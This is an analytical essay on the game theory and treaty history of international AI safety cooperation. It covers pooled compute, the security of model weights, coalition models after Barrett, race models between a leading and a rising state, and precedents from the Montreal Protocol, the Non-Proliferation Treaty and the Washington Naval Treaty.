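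Compute comes close to being a public good only when states pool it for safety work and publish what they find. Even then, only the findings are available to everyone. Two teams cannot use the same machine time, so members need rules for sharing it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international Safety Project that would give researchers exceptional computing resources and access to models. It would publish safety findings for the world, while members could own other commercially valuable inventions together or license them cheaply. The findings would be a public good, and the inventions would be a club good that gives states a selfish reason to join.

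Bucknall and colleagues also discuss a shared research cluster modeled on the physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station. Such projects can face long delays, and ITER, a fusion project that includes rival powers, is nine years behind schedule. Members could also divert a safety cluster to harmful work, although other users would be more likely to notice than if the machines were in a national laboratory.

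Compute is useful for bargaining because its owner can grant, measure and withdraw access to it. A state can offer chips or cloud time to a government that joins an agreement and stop supplying one that breaks it, but it cannot take back a published paper. This bargaining power is greatest where a few owners hold most of the supply, as the five largest American owners do now. It shrinks as a rising state builds its own chips, and refusing access can give that state a stronger reason to build them.

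### Restraint and the security of models

Much of the danger from advanced AI depends on the most capable model anyone has built, and therefore on whichever capable state shows the least restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, built a mathematical model with this structure, though they do not call restraint a weakest-link good. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to top speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm exceeds the threshold, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

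Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the threshold. They do better by keeping to the speed of safety than by racing together if

*λ* > (1 − *g*) × *k*

Here *λ* is the risk of disaster from racing, as a constant yearly rate, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed, and *k* is the yearly growth in each firm's profit when both race. If profits grow by 10 per cent a year in a race and safety advances at 40 per cent of top speed, profits grow by 4 per cent a year at the safe pace. Holding back lowers growth by 6 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the risk of disaster from racing is above 6 per cent a year.

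The firms may race even when both would be better off holding back. In a middle range of risk, the model has one equilibrium in which they pace themselves and another in which they race. A firm that expects its rival to race gains little safety by stopping, because the rival will advance the frontier anyway. The model has only the racing equilibrium at lower risk and only the pacing one at higher risk. Faster safety progress and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

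In this model, a firm that is behind does not add to the risk by racing until it catches up. The leader can pause in the meantime to let safety catch up, although it gives up part of its lead. This supports Amodei's claim that American companies can slow down by as much as their lead. If China refused to slow down, an American pause could not last as long, but it would not be undone at once. The model leaves out the harm that a less advanced AI system could do in the wrong hands, so a follower's conduct may matter before it catches up.

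Hirshleifer's optimistic conclusion about weakest-link goods is harder to apply to restraint. In his account, someone who does too little saves some effort but then suffers with everyone else. A state that races to develop AI may also gain markets and military power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think others are not adopting similar measures.

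Not every country has to take part. Anomaly's review *Why Cooperate?* (2009) notes that the world could limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, because they emit so little. Restraint in frontier AI likewise depends on the few states that could reach the frontier, currently mainly the United States and China, and on the countries that host their data centres.

The security of *model weights*, a model's trained parameters, follows a similar pattern. A developer has a strong private reason to guard its weights because they are worth a lot of money, but it has less reason to pay for protection against the harm a thief might do to others. If several developers have models of similar ability, a thief can target the least secure one, however much the others spend on security.

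Once a model's weights are released openly, no one needs to steal them. If open-weight models are about six months behind closed ones, tight security at a leading company may keep a given level of capability from becoming widely available for only about that long. Distillation can also copy some of a model's abilities without anyone stealing its weights. Security still delays the spread of capabilities, which can be valuable if governments and companies use the time to prepare.

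Rivals can cooperate on security without revealing to each other how their defences work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for protecting model weights, and ways for outsiders to check a company's precautions without seeing the weights. The nearest precedent is the inspection of civilian nuclear sites. The details of each company's defences would have to stay secret.

### When safety research helps a rival

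Sharing also becomes risky when the same method makes a model both safer and more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. This makes models better behaved and more useful. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox". They give interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as another example, since understanding a model better can help its developers supervise it and build a stronger one.

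When a rival free-rides by copying a purely protective method, it makes everyone safer. If the method is dual-use, the rival may also close part of its gap with the leader, which gives the leader a reason to withhold the research even if the rival would have used it to prevent accidents.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of *permissive action links*, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. An unauthorised Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. AI safety methods are likewise easiest to share when they also protect the country sharing them and can be explained without giving away secrets.

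Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical work. *Verification* means checking claims about AI, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model. *Protocols* are written procedures and standards. *Infrastructure* means shared software and computing facilities. *Evaluations* are tests of what a model can do. For each area, they judged the risk that working with a rival would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm.

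| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

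They concluded that cooperation is easier on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure. They did not rank the areas within each pair or rule out cooperation on the riskier pair. The ratings are their own judgements about risk, and they did not weigh the benefits of each area.

Protocols are well suited to cooperation because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes push for international standards that favour themselves. Verification adds little to a model's abilities, but inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security systems. A rival that helped design the verification tools might also hide a flaw in them that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues think that publishing the tools' code and rewarding people who find flaws would reduce this danger.

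The rating for evaluations is less reassuring, because governments so often propose joint testing first. To find the worst a model can do, testers have to bring out its full ability, and their techniques can be useful to a developer. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. A precise test of a dangerous ability could also guide someone trying to build it. Tests for skill with weapons or cyberattacks may require secret knowledge, while tests for false or biased answers usually do not. Governments could begin with the less sensitive tests, though these do not address the gravest risks.

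Blomquist and colleagues are more optimistic about testing protocols, which they consider separable from work on capabilities except when an evaluation needs sophisticated AI reasoning. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a government could share the general procedure for a test and withhold the techniques and questions that would help a rival most.

### Where the public-good label misleads

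Researchers in both China and the West support treating AI safety as a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues, who include researchers at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities and at Western institutions, made the case in a March 2025 paper. Their basic argument is that the market supplies too little safety because a company pays the full cost of making its model safe but cannot charge everyone who benefits. Treating safety as a global public good gives governments a reason to fund it together and to build institutions for that purpose.

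Blomquist and colleagues do not recommend particular policies, and they discuss serious objections to the label. The main one is that it could weaken accountability. The few companies and states that develop the most advanced AI have the most power to make it safe, and they can more easily excuse themselves if safety becomes the duty of all humanity. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national rules, which keep it clear who is responsible, and building international ones on top of them. Nuclear safety developed this way. The accident at Three Mile Island led first to reforms in the United States, which later contributed to international standards.

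The objection can go further. If a factory stops poisoning a river, its neighbours benefit but do not owe it a share of the cost. Likewise, a developer that makes its own model safe is mostly preventing harm it would otherwise have caused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such harm as a market failure, because the cost of developing a product does not include the harm it does to society.

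On this view, neither the United States nor China free-rides when the other spends money on the safety of its own models, because each state owes basic care over its own developers whatever the other does. The idea of a fair share suits joint research, help for poorer countries and international testing, where a state pays for more than managing the risks from its own developers.

The label also suggests that safety is something states produce and pay for, which is a poor description of restraint. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett discussed "mutual restraint" in its own chapter, separate from those on the three ways of combining effort, and described it as agreement on what states ought not to do.

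Another difficulty is that governments may not want the same thing. Anomaly criticised Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover human rights and bans on some kinds of cloning, where people disagree about what is good. The idea works best for outcomes that almost everyone wants, whatever their moral beliefs. Preventing an AI system from escaping control is probably such an outcome, but removing "harmful" political content probably isn't, because the Chinese and American governments would disagree about what to remove.

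Finally, a broad definition of safety makes contributions easy to exaggerate. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability as safety work. Some methods do serve both purposes, so outsiders may struggle to prove that a developer is exaggerating. If states promised to spend a fixed share of their AI budgets on safety, each would have a reason to count research that mainly made its own models more capable. It would then appear to meet its commitment while funding work it had already planned.

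## Why a rising state may stay out of an agreement, or join and later leave

Some governments may decide they are better off not signing an agreement. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, called treaties voluntary in two senses. A state need not join, and a state that has joined may still break its promise, because no world court or police force can reliably stop it. A treaty therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, which means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

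Barrett thought that negotiators often overlook this. In the talks on the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gases, they concentrated on targets and timetables and neglected how to keep countries in. Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) argues that stricter limits in Kyoto's successor would achieve nothing by themselves, because a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance.

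### Why large coalitions shrink

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to work out how much such treaties can achieve. In one, the members of an agreement do what is best for them as a group, each outsider does what is best for itself, and any country may join or leave.

A simplified version has ten equal states. When a state holds back, it loses 10 units and every state, including itself, gains 3. No state will hold back alone, because it would lose 10 to gain 3. A group of three won't hold back either, because each member's restraint brings the group only 9. With a fourth member, each state's restraint brings the group 12, so all four hold back. Each member then gains 12 and loses 10, for a net gain of 2, while the six outsiders gain 12 and lose nothing.

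| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 27 |

Each of the four states stays in the group because, if it left, the other three would stop holding back and it would lose its gain of 2. A fifth state has no such reason to join, since joining would cut its gain from 12 to 5.

If all ten joined, each would net 20, but any of them could leave and get 27 while the other nine carried on. The nine could threaten to stop if anyone left, but nobody would believe the threat, because they would net 17 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. Barrett's model excludes threats that would hurt the states making them. States therefore keep leaving until only four remain, and the world gains 80 in total instead of 200.

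The members of a real agreement can also choose how much to do. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's account of Barrett's model gives an example in which ten countries decide how much pollution to cut. Members cut more as the group grows, because each considers the benefit to the other members. Even so, only three countries sign. They earn 4,600 each, compared with 3,800 without an agreement, while the outsiders earn 6,200 each. A fourth country would earn 5,600 if it signed, which is less than it earns by staying out. The agreement achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

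Neither example explains which countries join, since every country would prefer to stay out. FAO notes that membership is easier to explain when countries differ, because some gain more from joining than others.

### When one state matters more than the rest

China is larger in AI than most states, so suppose that one of the ten states is large and the other nine are as before. The large state's restraint takes 20 from it and gives 9 to every state, including itself. If it holds back, it has a net loss of 11.

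By joining, the large state can persuade at most three small states to hold back, because a group of four small states would hold back without it. Those three would bring it a benefit of 9, less than the 11 it loses by joining. It therefore never joins without payment, however many others have joined.

Two small states could pay the large state to join them. In this group of three, the large state's restraint is worth 27 to the members and costs 20. The small states do not restrain themselves, because their own restraint would still be worth only 9 to the group and cost 10. Each small state gains 9 from the large state's restraint and is willing to pay up to that amount, because if either left, the restraint would be worth only 18 to the remaining pair and the large state would stop. The large state also gains 9, so it needs at least 11 more to cover its cost. The group can therefore hold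 if the two small states pay it between 11 and 18 in total.

The other seven states gain 9 each without contributing. None of them would join, because a fourth member would make it worthwhile for the small states to hold back too, and the new member's gain would fall from 9 to 8.

The large state can net at most 7 from this arrangement, but it would get 12 without contributing if four small states formed a coalition on their own. A rising state may therefore refuse a fair offer, hoping that others will act first. Barrett cautioned that payments alone rarely sustain more cooperation, because the states that promise to pay may themselves free-ride.

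### Why wide agreements tend to be weak

Suppose the ten states are equal again and each state's restraint still costs it 10, but now gives every state 1.1 instead of 3. Restraint is worthwhile only if all ten take part, in which case each gets 11 and nets 1. All ten will join, because the agreement would collapse if any one left. But the world gains only 10 in total, compared with 80 from the coalition of four in the original example.

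FAO reports the same pattern in Barrett's fuller model. When many countries share a problem, most of them sign an agreement only if full cooperation would achieve little more than acting separately would.

Negotiators can also attract signatures by asking for very little. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992, and FAO raises the possibility that these countries only agreed to do what they would have done anyway. The Bletchley Declaration on AI, signed by 28 countries in 2023, expressed concern about catastrophic risks but set no limits on developers. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an agreement has changed anyone's behaviour. Governments that want strict rules may have to begin with a few states.

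This is a problem for duties that dozens of countries would have to carry out, such as supervising data centres. It matters less for restraint in frontier AI development, a weakest-link good that depends mainly on the United States and China. Each is as indispensable as a member of the coalition of four. In Barrett's model, both countries sign if there are only two. He also saw a huge difference between two-player and three-player games, and thought that small groups cooperate more easily.

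But in the model, the two countries are equals and their strength never changes. A rising state may find an agreement attractive when it signs but burdensome ten years later.

### Promises that a change in power can break

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives one reason states sometimes fail to reach one, the *commitment problem*: a state may reject a good settlement because it expects the other side to break it later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can prevent a settlement even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

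The same reasoning applies to an AI race. Suppose a leader and a follower have benefits of 100 to divide in each of two years. A race would destroy a tenth of the benefits and fix each side's share from then on. If they raced now, the leader would win 90 per cent of the remaining 180, or 162. By the second year, the follower will have caught up and could win 45 by racing. No promise it makes today will stop it from demanding at least that much, so the leader can expect at most 55 in the second year. Even if the follower gave up the whole 100 in the first year, the leader would get only 155 without a race. It therefore races now, although the two could have divided the full 200 if they had not raced.

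If the follower were catching up more slowly and could win only 30 per cent in a second-year race, it could demand just 27. The leader could then get up to 173 by waiting, and a deal would be possible. So the speed of the follower's rise matters as well as its size.

The United States, which leads in AI, fears that China will accept limits while it is behind and abandon them once it catches up. The United States would then have given up its lead without getting a lasting commitment in return.

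China fears that an agreement will keep it in second place. A treaty that held Chinese and American computing power at present levels would preserve the large American advantage. If the United States then left the treaty, and China had stopped building data centres in the meantime, China would have to resume the race from further behind.

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan, then a rising naval power, accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to either Britain or the United States. It later demanded equality, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and was free of the limits by the end of 1936. The treaty was useful because it held for more than a decade, but a fixed ratio was unlikely to satisfy a state with growing ambitions.

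An agreement could instead raise the follower's limits on a schedule both sides know from the start. The follower would not be stuck in second place, and the leader would know what it was conceding. This would not help if power shifted as fast as in the first version of the example, where no division of the benefits satisfies both sides.

The problem is most dangerous when the leader or the follower attacks to stop the other's progress. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a government may take preventive action if it fears that a rival will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces, even if the fear has no technical basis. Brundage likewise thinks that such a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

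### How much the future has to count

Keohane argued that repeated dealings discourage cheating. Game theorists formalize this with four payoffs. In each round, a state gets *T*, the temptation, if it races while the other state holds back; *R*, the reward, if both hold back; *P*, the punishment, if both race; and *S*, the sucker's payoff, if it holds back while the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* is the highest, followed by *R*, *P* and *S*.

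Suppose each state holds back until the other cheats and then races for ever, a strategy that game theorists call a *grim trigger*. Cheating brings an immediate gain of *T* − *R* and costs *R* − *P* in every later round. How much those later losses matter depends on *w*, the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one, which lies between 0 and 1. Cooperation holds if

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

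With *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *T* = 5, a state that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round, so *w* has to be at least 0.5 for cooperation to last. If *T* rises to 9, the immediate gain is 6 and *w* has to be at least 0.75. Cooperation therefore requires more patience from both states when the gain from racing alone is larger, even if the benefits of cooperation stay the same. *S* does not appear in the formula because a state deciding whether to cheat expects the other to hold back.

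The weight *w* also includes the chance that there will be a next round. If both sides know which round is the last, they will race in it because there is no later cooperation to lose. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. AI development may have such a final round if one country becomes so powerful that it no longer needs the other's cooperation.

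The formula also overstates how well punishment deters cheating. Once one state has cheated, both would be better off resuming cooperation than racing forever, and a state that expects to be forgiven has less reason to comply. In the second of his 1994 models, Barrett allowed only punishments that the countries would not want to renegotiate afterwards, and found that environmental agreements could achieve little.

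How long cheating takes to discover affects how tempting it is. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, and they also worked out how long a rival can take to notice cheating without ruining an agreement.

To illustrate the formula, suppose that a firm racing at full speed raises its own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. Safety advances at 40 per cent of the firms' top speed, and the firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year.

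| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Longest delay at which the firms can keep to the speed of safety |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | They race even without a delay |
| 6.5% | About 9 months |
| 7% | About 19 months |
| 8% | About 3 years and 5 months |
| 12% or more | Any delay |

These numbers come from invented profit rates and do not indicate how fast inspectors would have to work in practice. They do show that the result is sensitive to the firms' estimate of the risk. If that estimate falls from 7 to 6.5 per cent, the firms need to discover cheating twice as fast. If it is 12 per cent or more, each firm would rather keep pace with safety even if it could race in secret for years. Racing remains a possible outcome in every row, because a firm that expects its rival to race may race too.

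### When racing is a dilemma and when it is a matter of trust

In a one-time prisoner's dilemma between two states, each will race even if it is certain the other will hold back. In a coordination game, each would hold back if it were sure the other would too, so the problem is mistrust. Which game describes AI depends on how the prize for winning compares with the danger.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents accidents, misuse or war.

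Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. A country that is careful while its rival accelerates has a 30 per cent chance of coming first. If both are careful or both accelerate, each has a 50 per cent chance. One country's average payoffs are as follows:

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates, the other is careful | 66 | 56 |
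| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| It is careful, the other accelerates | 34 | 24 |

If the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is 20, each country does better by matching the other's choice, whether that is to be careful or to accelerate. The threshold between the two cases is 16, which is the increase in a country's chance of winning from accelerating alone (20 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place (80).

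Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In the first column, a country that accelerates alone expects to gain 6 when AGI arrives, so being careful must bring it more than accelerating does in the meantime. The difference must be 6 per round if AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but only about 0.7 if the chance is 10 per cent. An agreement would thus be easier to make while AGI still seems far off, although governments may then see less need for one. In practice, a country may well gain more in the meantime by accelerating, since it can sell its better models. In that case, the threat of a permanent race might still keep both countries careful, provided that they gain more in the meantime when both are careful than when both accelerate.

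Sometimes states don't reach an agreement because both prefer racing to mutual restraint, which game theorists call *deadlock*. For example, in the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both develop AI unsafely, and 1 each if both develop it safely. These per-round payoffs leave out the risk of disaster, which affects only the total. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Restraint is therefore better for both if the final risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent. A government that judges each step of AI development separately could miss this.

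Some researchers reach firmer conclusions by assuming them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out the damage a disaster would do, so a country that slows down alone always looks less secure.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as the case for a race does, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. It concludes that a race would raise the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the technology, so two rational states should prefer to cooperate if they can trust each other. This conclusion depends on governments agreeing that these risks are that serious. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise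 suggests that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

These disagreements are mostly about how big the danger and the prize are. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of disaster.

Two governments may also estimate the shared cost differently, which gives them different incentives. Suppose Washington puts it at 20 and Beijing puts it at 10. Washington would be careful if it could trust Beijing, but Beijing would accelerate even if it trusted Washington completely. Inspections would not produce an agreement, because they would confirm that Washington was right to be suspicious. Evidence that persuaded Beijing to raise its estimate would be more useful.

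### How the gap between the rivals changes the race

The two countries in the model by Abraham and colleagues are identical, so neither is a rising state. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes that the two countries are identical, and that both learn about safety at the same fixed rate. Such models can explain why equally matched countries race, but they cannot predict what a follower will do while catching up.

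*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams of unequal capability to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets its capability by chance and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is its chance of avoiding a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, so at an enmity of 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

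If everyone knows how capable everyone else is, the leading team always wins, and it sets its safety at

*s* = *Δ* / *e*

up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At half the enmity, it accepts 40 per cent. A bigger lead thus allows more caution, as Amodei claimed, but better relations with China would also let American companies slow down further with the same lead.

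Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when teams can differ as much in capability as they can in safety.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | They know only their own capability | They know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
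| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in each situation, and adding more teams usually increases it. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its safety margin.

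This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who found that transparency makes restraint easier, but the two models make different assumptions. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot respond to each other, so they can use information only to judge how hard they have to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can watch the other's progress and react to it. An agreement between the United States and China would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. It would still make sense for inspectors to confirm that each side is keeping to the limits without revealing how capable its best models are.

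A follower may also be more careful than these racing teams. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can deploy a dangerous technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivalry is moderate or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A capable follower in a highly hostile rivalry may use it while still behind. China is capable, so the danger depends largely on how hostile the two governments are to each other.

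*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats leader and follower most directly. This preprint is about a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant fields. Each of two states chooses to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruins both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The disaster can harm a state more than winning would benefit it. The paper's formulas give these outcomes when the winner takes everything and fairly small differences in capability matter a great deal.

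| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the two are level) | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 75% | Below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

If a disaster would be twice as bad as winning would be good, a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning pauses while the follower races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome *subversion*. It comes closest to what Americans fear from China, since the follower uses the leader's caution to catch up. The leader still pauses because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from a disaster than from the follower.

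At the same cost, two evenly matched states could both pause if they trusted each other. A rising follower may therefore accept an agreement that it would have refused when it was far behind. But the period in which it is catching up is dangerous. When the leader has a 75 per cent chance of winning, both states race, because the follower would race whatever the leader did and the leader is no longer far enough ahead to pause alone.

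These numbers shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because Roussel and colleagues assume that each state chooses only once and that both consider disaster equally bad. A state that pauses in their model can still win, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to the ban they have in mind. Neither the follower nor the leader could win while a real ban lasted.

They also argue that governments increasingly believe a disaster would do great harm. Their evidence includes expert statements, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others have set up since 2023. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, so it is of little use for judging how the Chinese government sees the danger. China's view matters most in cases where the follower refuses to pause.

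The value of winning may be easier to change than the perceived harm of disaster. In the table, a state that loses the race safely gets nothing. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead, two evenly matched states could agree to pause when the perceived harm of disaster was about 0.8, half the previous figure. In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a state with a great lead in AGI could not reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or fully defend itself against them, and so could not safely invade it. On that view, China could accept coming second and the United States could accept losing its lead, provided both governments believed it.

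## What can bring a rising state in: money, technology and a say in the rules

A state that expects to do better outside an agreement may still join if the members offer it better terms. They can offer a *side payment*, meaning money, technology or access in return for joining or complying, or a share in writing and running the rules. Governments have tried both on rising states for a century, and the results have depended heavily on how close the state already was to having what the agreement restricted.

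### Ozone: a delay, a fund and a closed market

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India stayed out at first. Both used few CFCs per person but expected many millions of people to buy refrigerators, and rich countries had caused nearly all the damage by then. The original treaty let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay their cuts by ten years. It also restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs and, later, in some products that contained them.

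China and India wanted more before they would join. At a meeting in London in 1990, the members created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. It was set at $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined, chiefly China and India. The members also accepted that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and on access to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

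China stopped making almost all CFCs in mid-2007, two and a half years before its deadline, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later they traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again once the Chinese authorities cracked down.

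The parts of the offer reinforced each other. The trade limits made staying out more costly as more countries joined, the fund made joining cheaper, and the delay had a fixed end. But China did not have to give up anything it valued for its own sake, because a refrigerator works just as well with a different coolant. Some AI safety duties are similar, because a company that adds a safeguard or reports an incident can still sell its model. Restraint in developing AI capabilities is much less like the ozone case, because governments want the capabilities themselves.

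### Nuclear weapons: two classes of member

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, recognises only states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how other governments objected to the first American and Soviet draft, which offered them nothing in return for accepting permanently lower status. Several of these governments could have built a bomb within a decade. The two superpowers then added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology with them.

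Scholars disagree about how much this promise mattered. Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping the states that signed, and that it shared technology with some that did not. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning support for the treaty, and that after India's nuclear test in 1974 most suppliers made membership of non-proliferation agreements a condition of their help. Some studies, however, found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme.

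Neither of the rising states fits the bargain well. China had tested a bomb in 1964, so the treaty offered it the status of a nuclear-weapon state from the beginning. China nevertheless denounced the treaty for years as a tool of the superpowers. It joined only in March 1992, without giving up any warheads. In 2004 it entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on the conditions for selling nuclear technology. Its arsenal kept growing and reached about 600 warheads by 2025.

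India had no bomb by the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It refused to accept that status while neighbouring China had nuclear weapons. After its nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998, India faced decades of restrictions on nuclear trade. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India at the urging of the United States. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors, and it kept its weapons without joining the treaty.

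Civilian technology therefore helped to win over states without a bomb, but China joined for other reasons and India never joined. If an AI treaty divided states into those that may build frontier models and those that may not, China would expect to be in the first group. India and the Gulf states would have to decide whether the benefits offered to the second group were worth accepting the restriction. The line between the groups would also be harder to draw than it was for nuclear weapons, because a nuclear test happens on a known date and no similar event separates a frontier model from one just below the frontier.

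### Battleships: security in return for a smaller fleet

Of the four regimes, only the Washington Naval Treaty required a rising state close to the frontier to stay behind. Japan's delegates arrived wanting 70 per cent of the American battleship tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 per cent.

Japan got security in exchange. Britain and the United States promised not to build new bases or fortifications in most of their western Pacific possessions, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet would then have to fight far from its main bases, so a smaller Japanese navy could still defend its home waters. Japan also avoided a shipbuilding race that it could not afford.

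The members later improved the offer. The London treaty of 1930 gave Japan 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines. Many Japanese naval officers still saw the treaty as a humiliation, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. Four years later Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

The battleship negotiations closely resemble the AI case in that a few powers bargained over the means of military strength. Battleships were easier to limit, though, because they took years to build and anyone could count them. The history also suggests that, in return for restraint, a near-equal might want assurance about how the leader will use its advantage. An American promise not to use AI against China's nuclear forces would be roughly equivalent to the ban on fortifications, but China could watch a harbour in Guam far more easily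 than a military AI programme.

### Climate: from duties for a few to pledges by all

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries were to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. China and India ratified it without having to limit their own emissions. They could also sell rich countries credits for projects that reduced emissions, and China supplied more than half of these credits.

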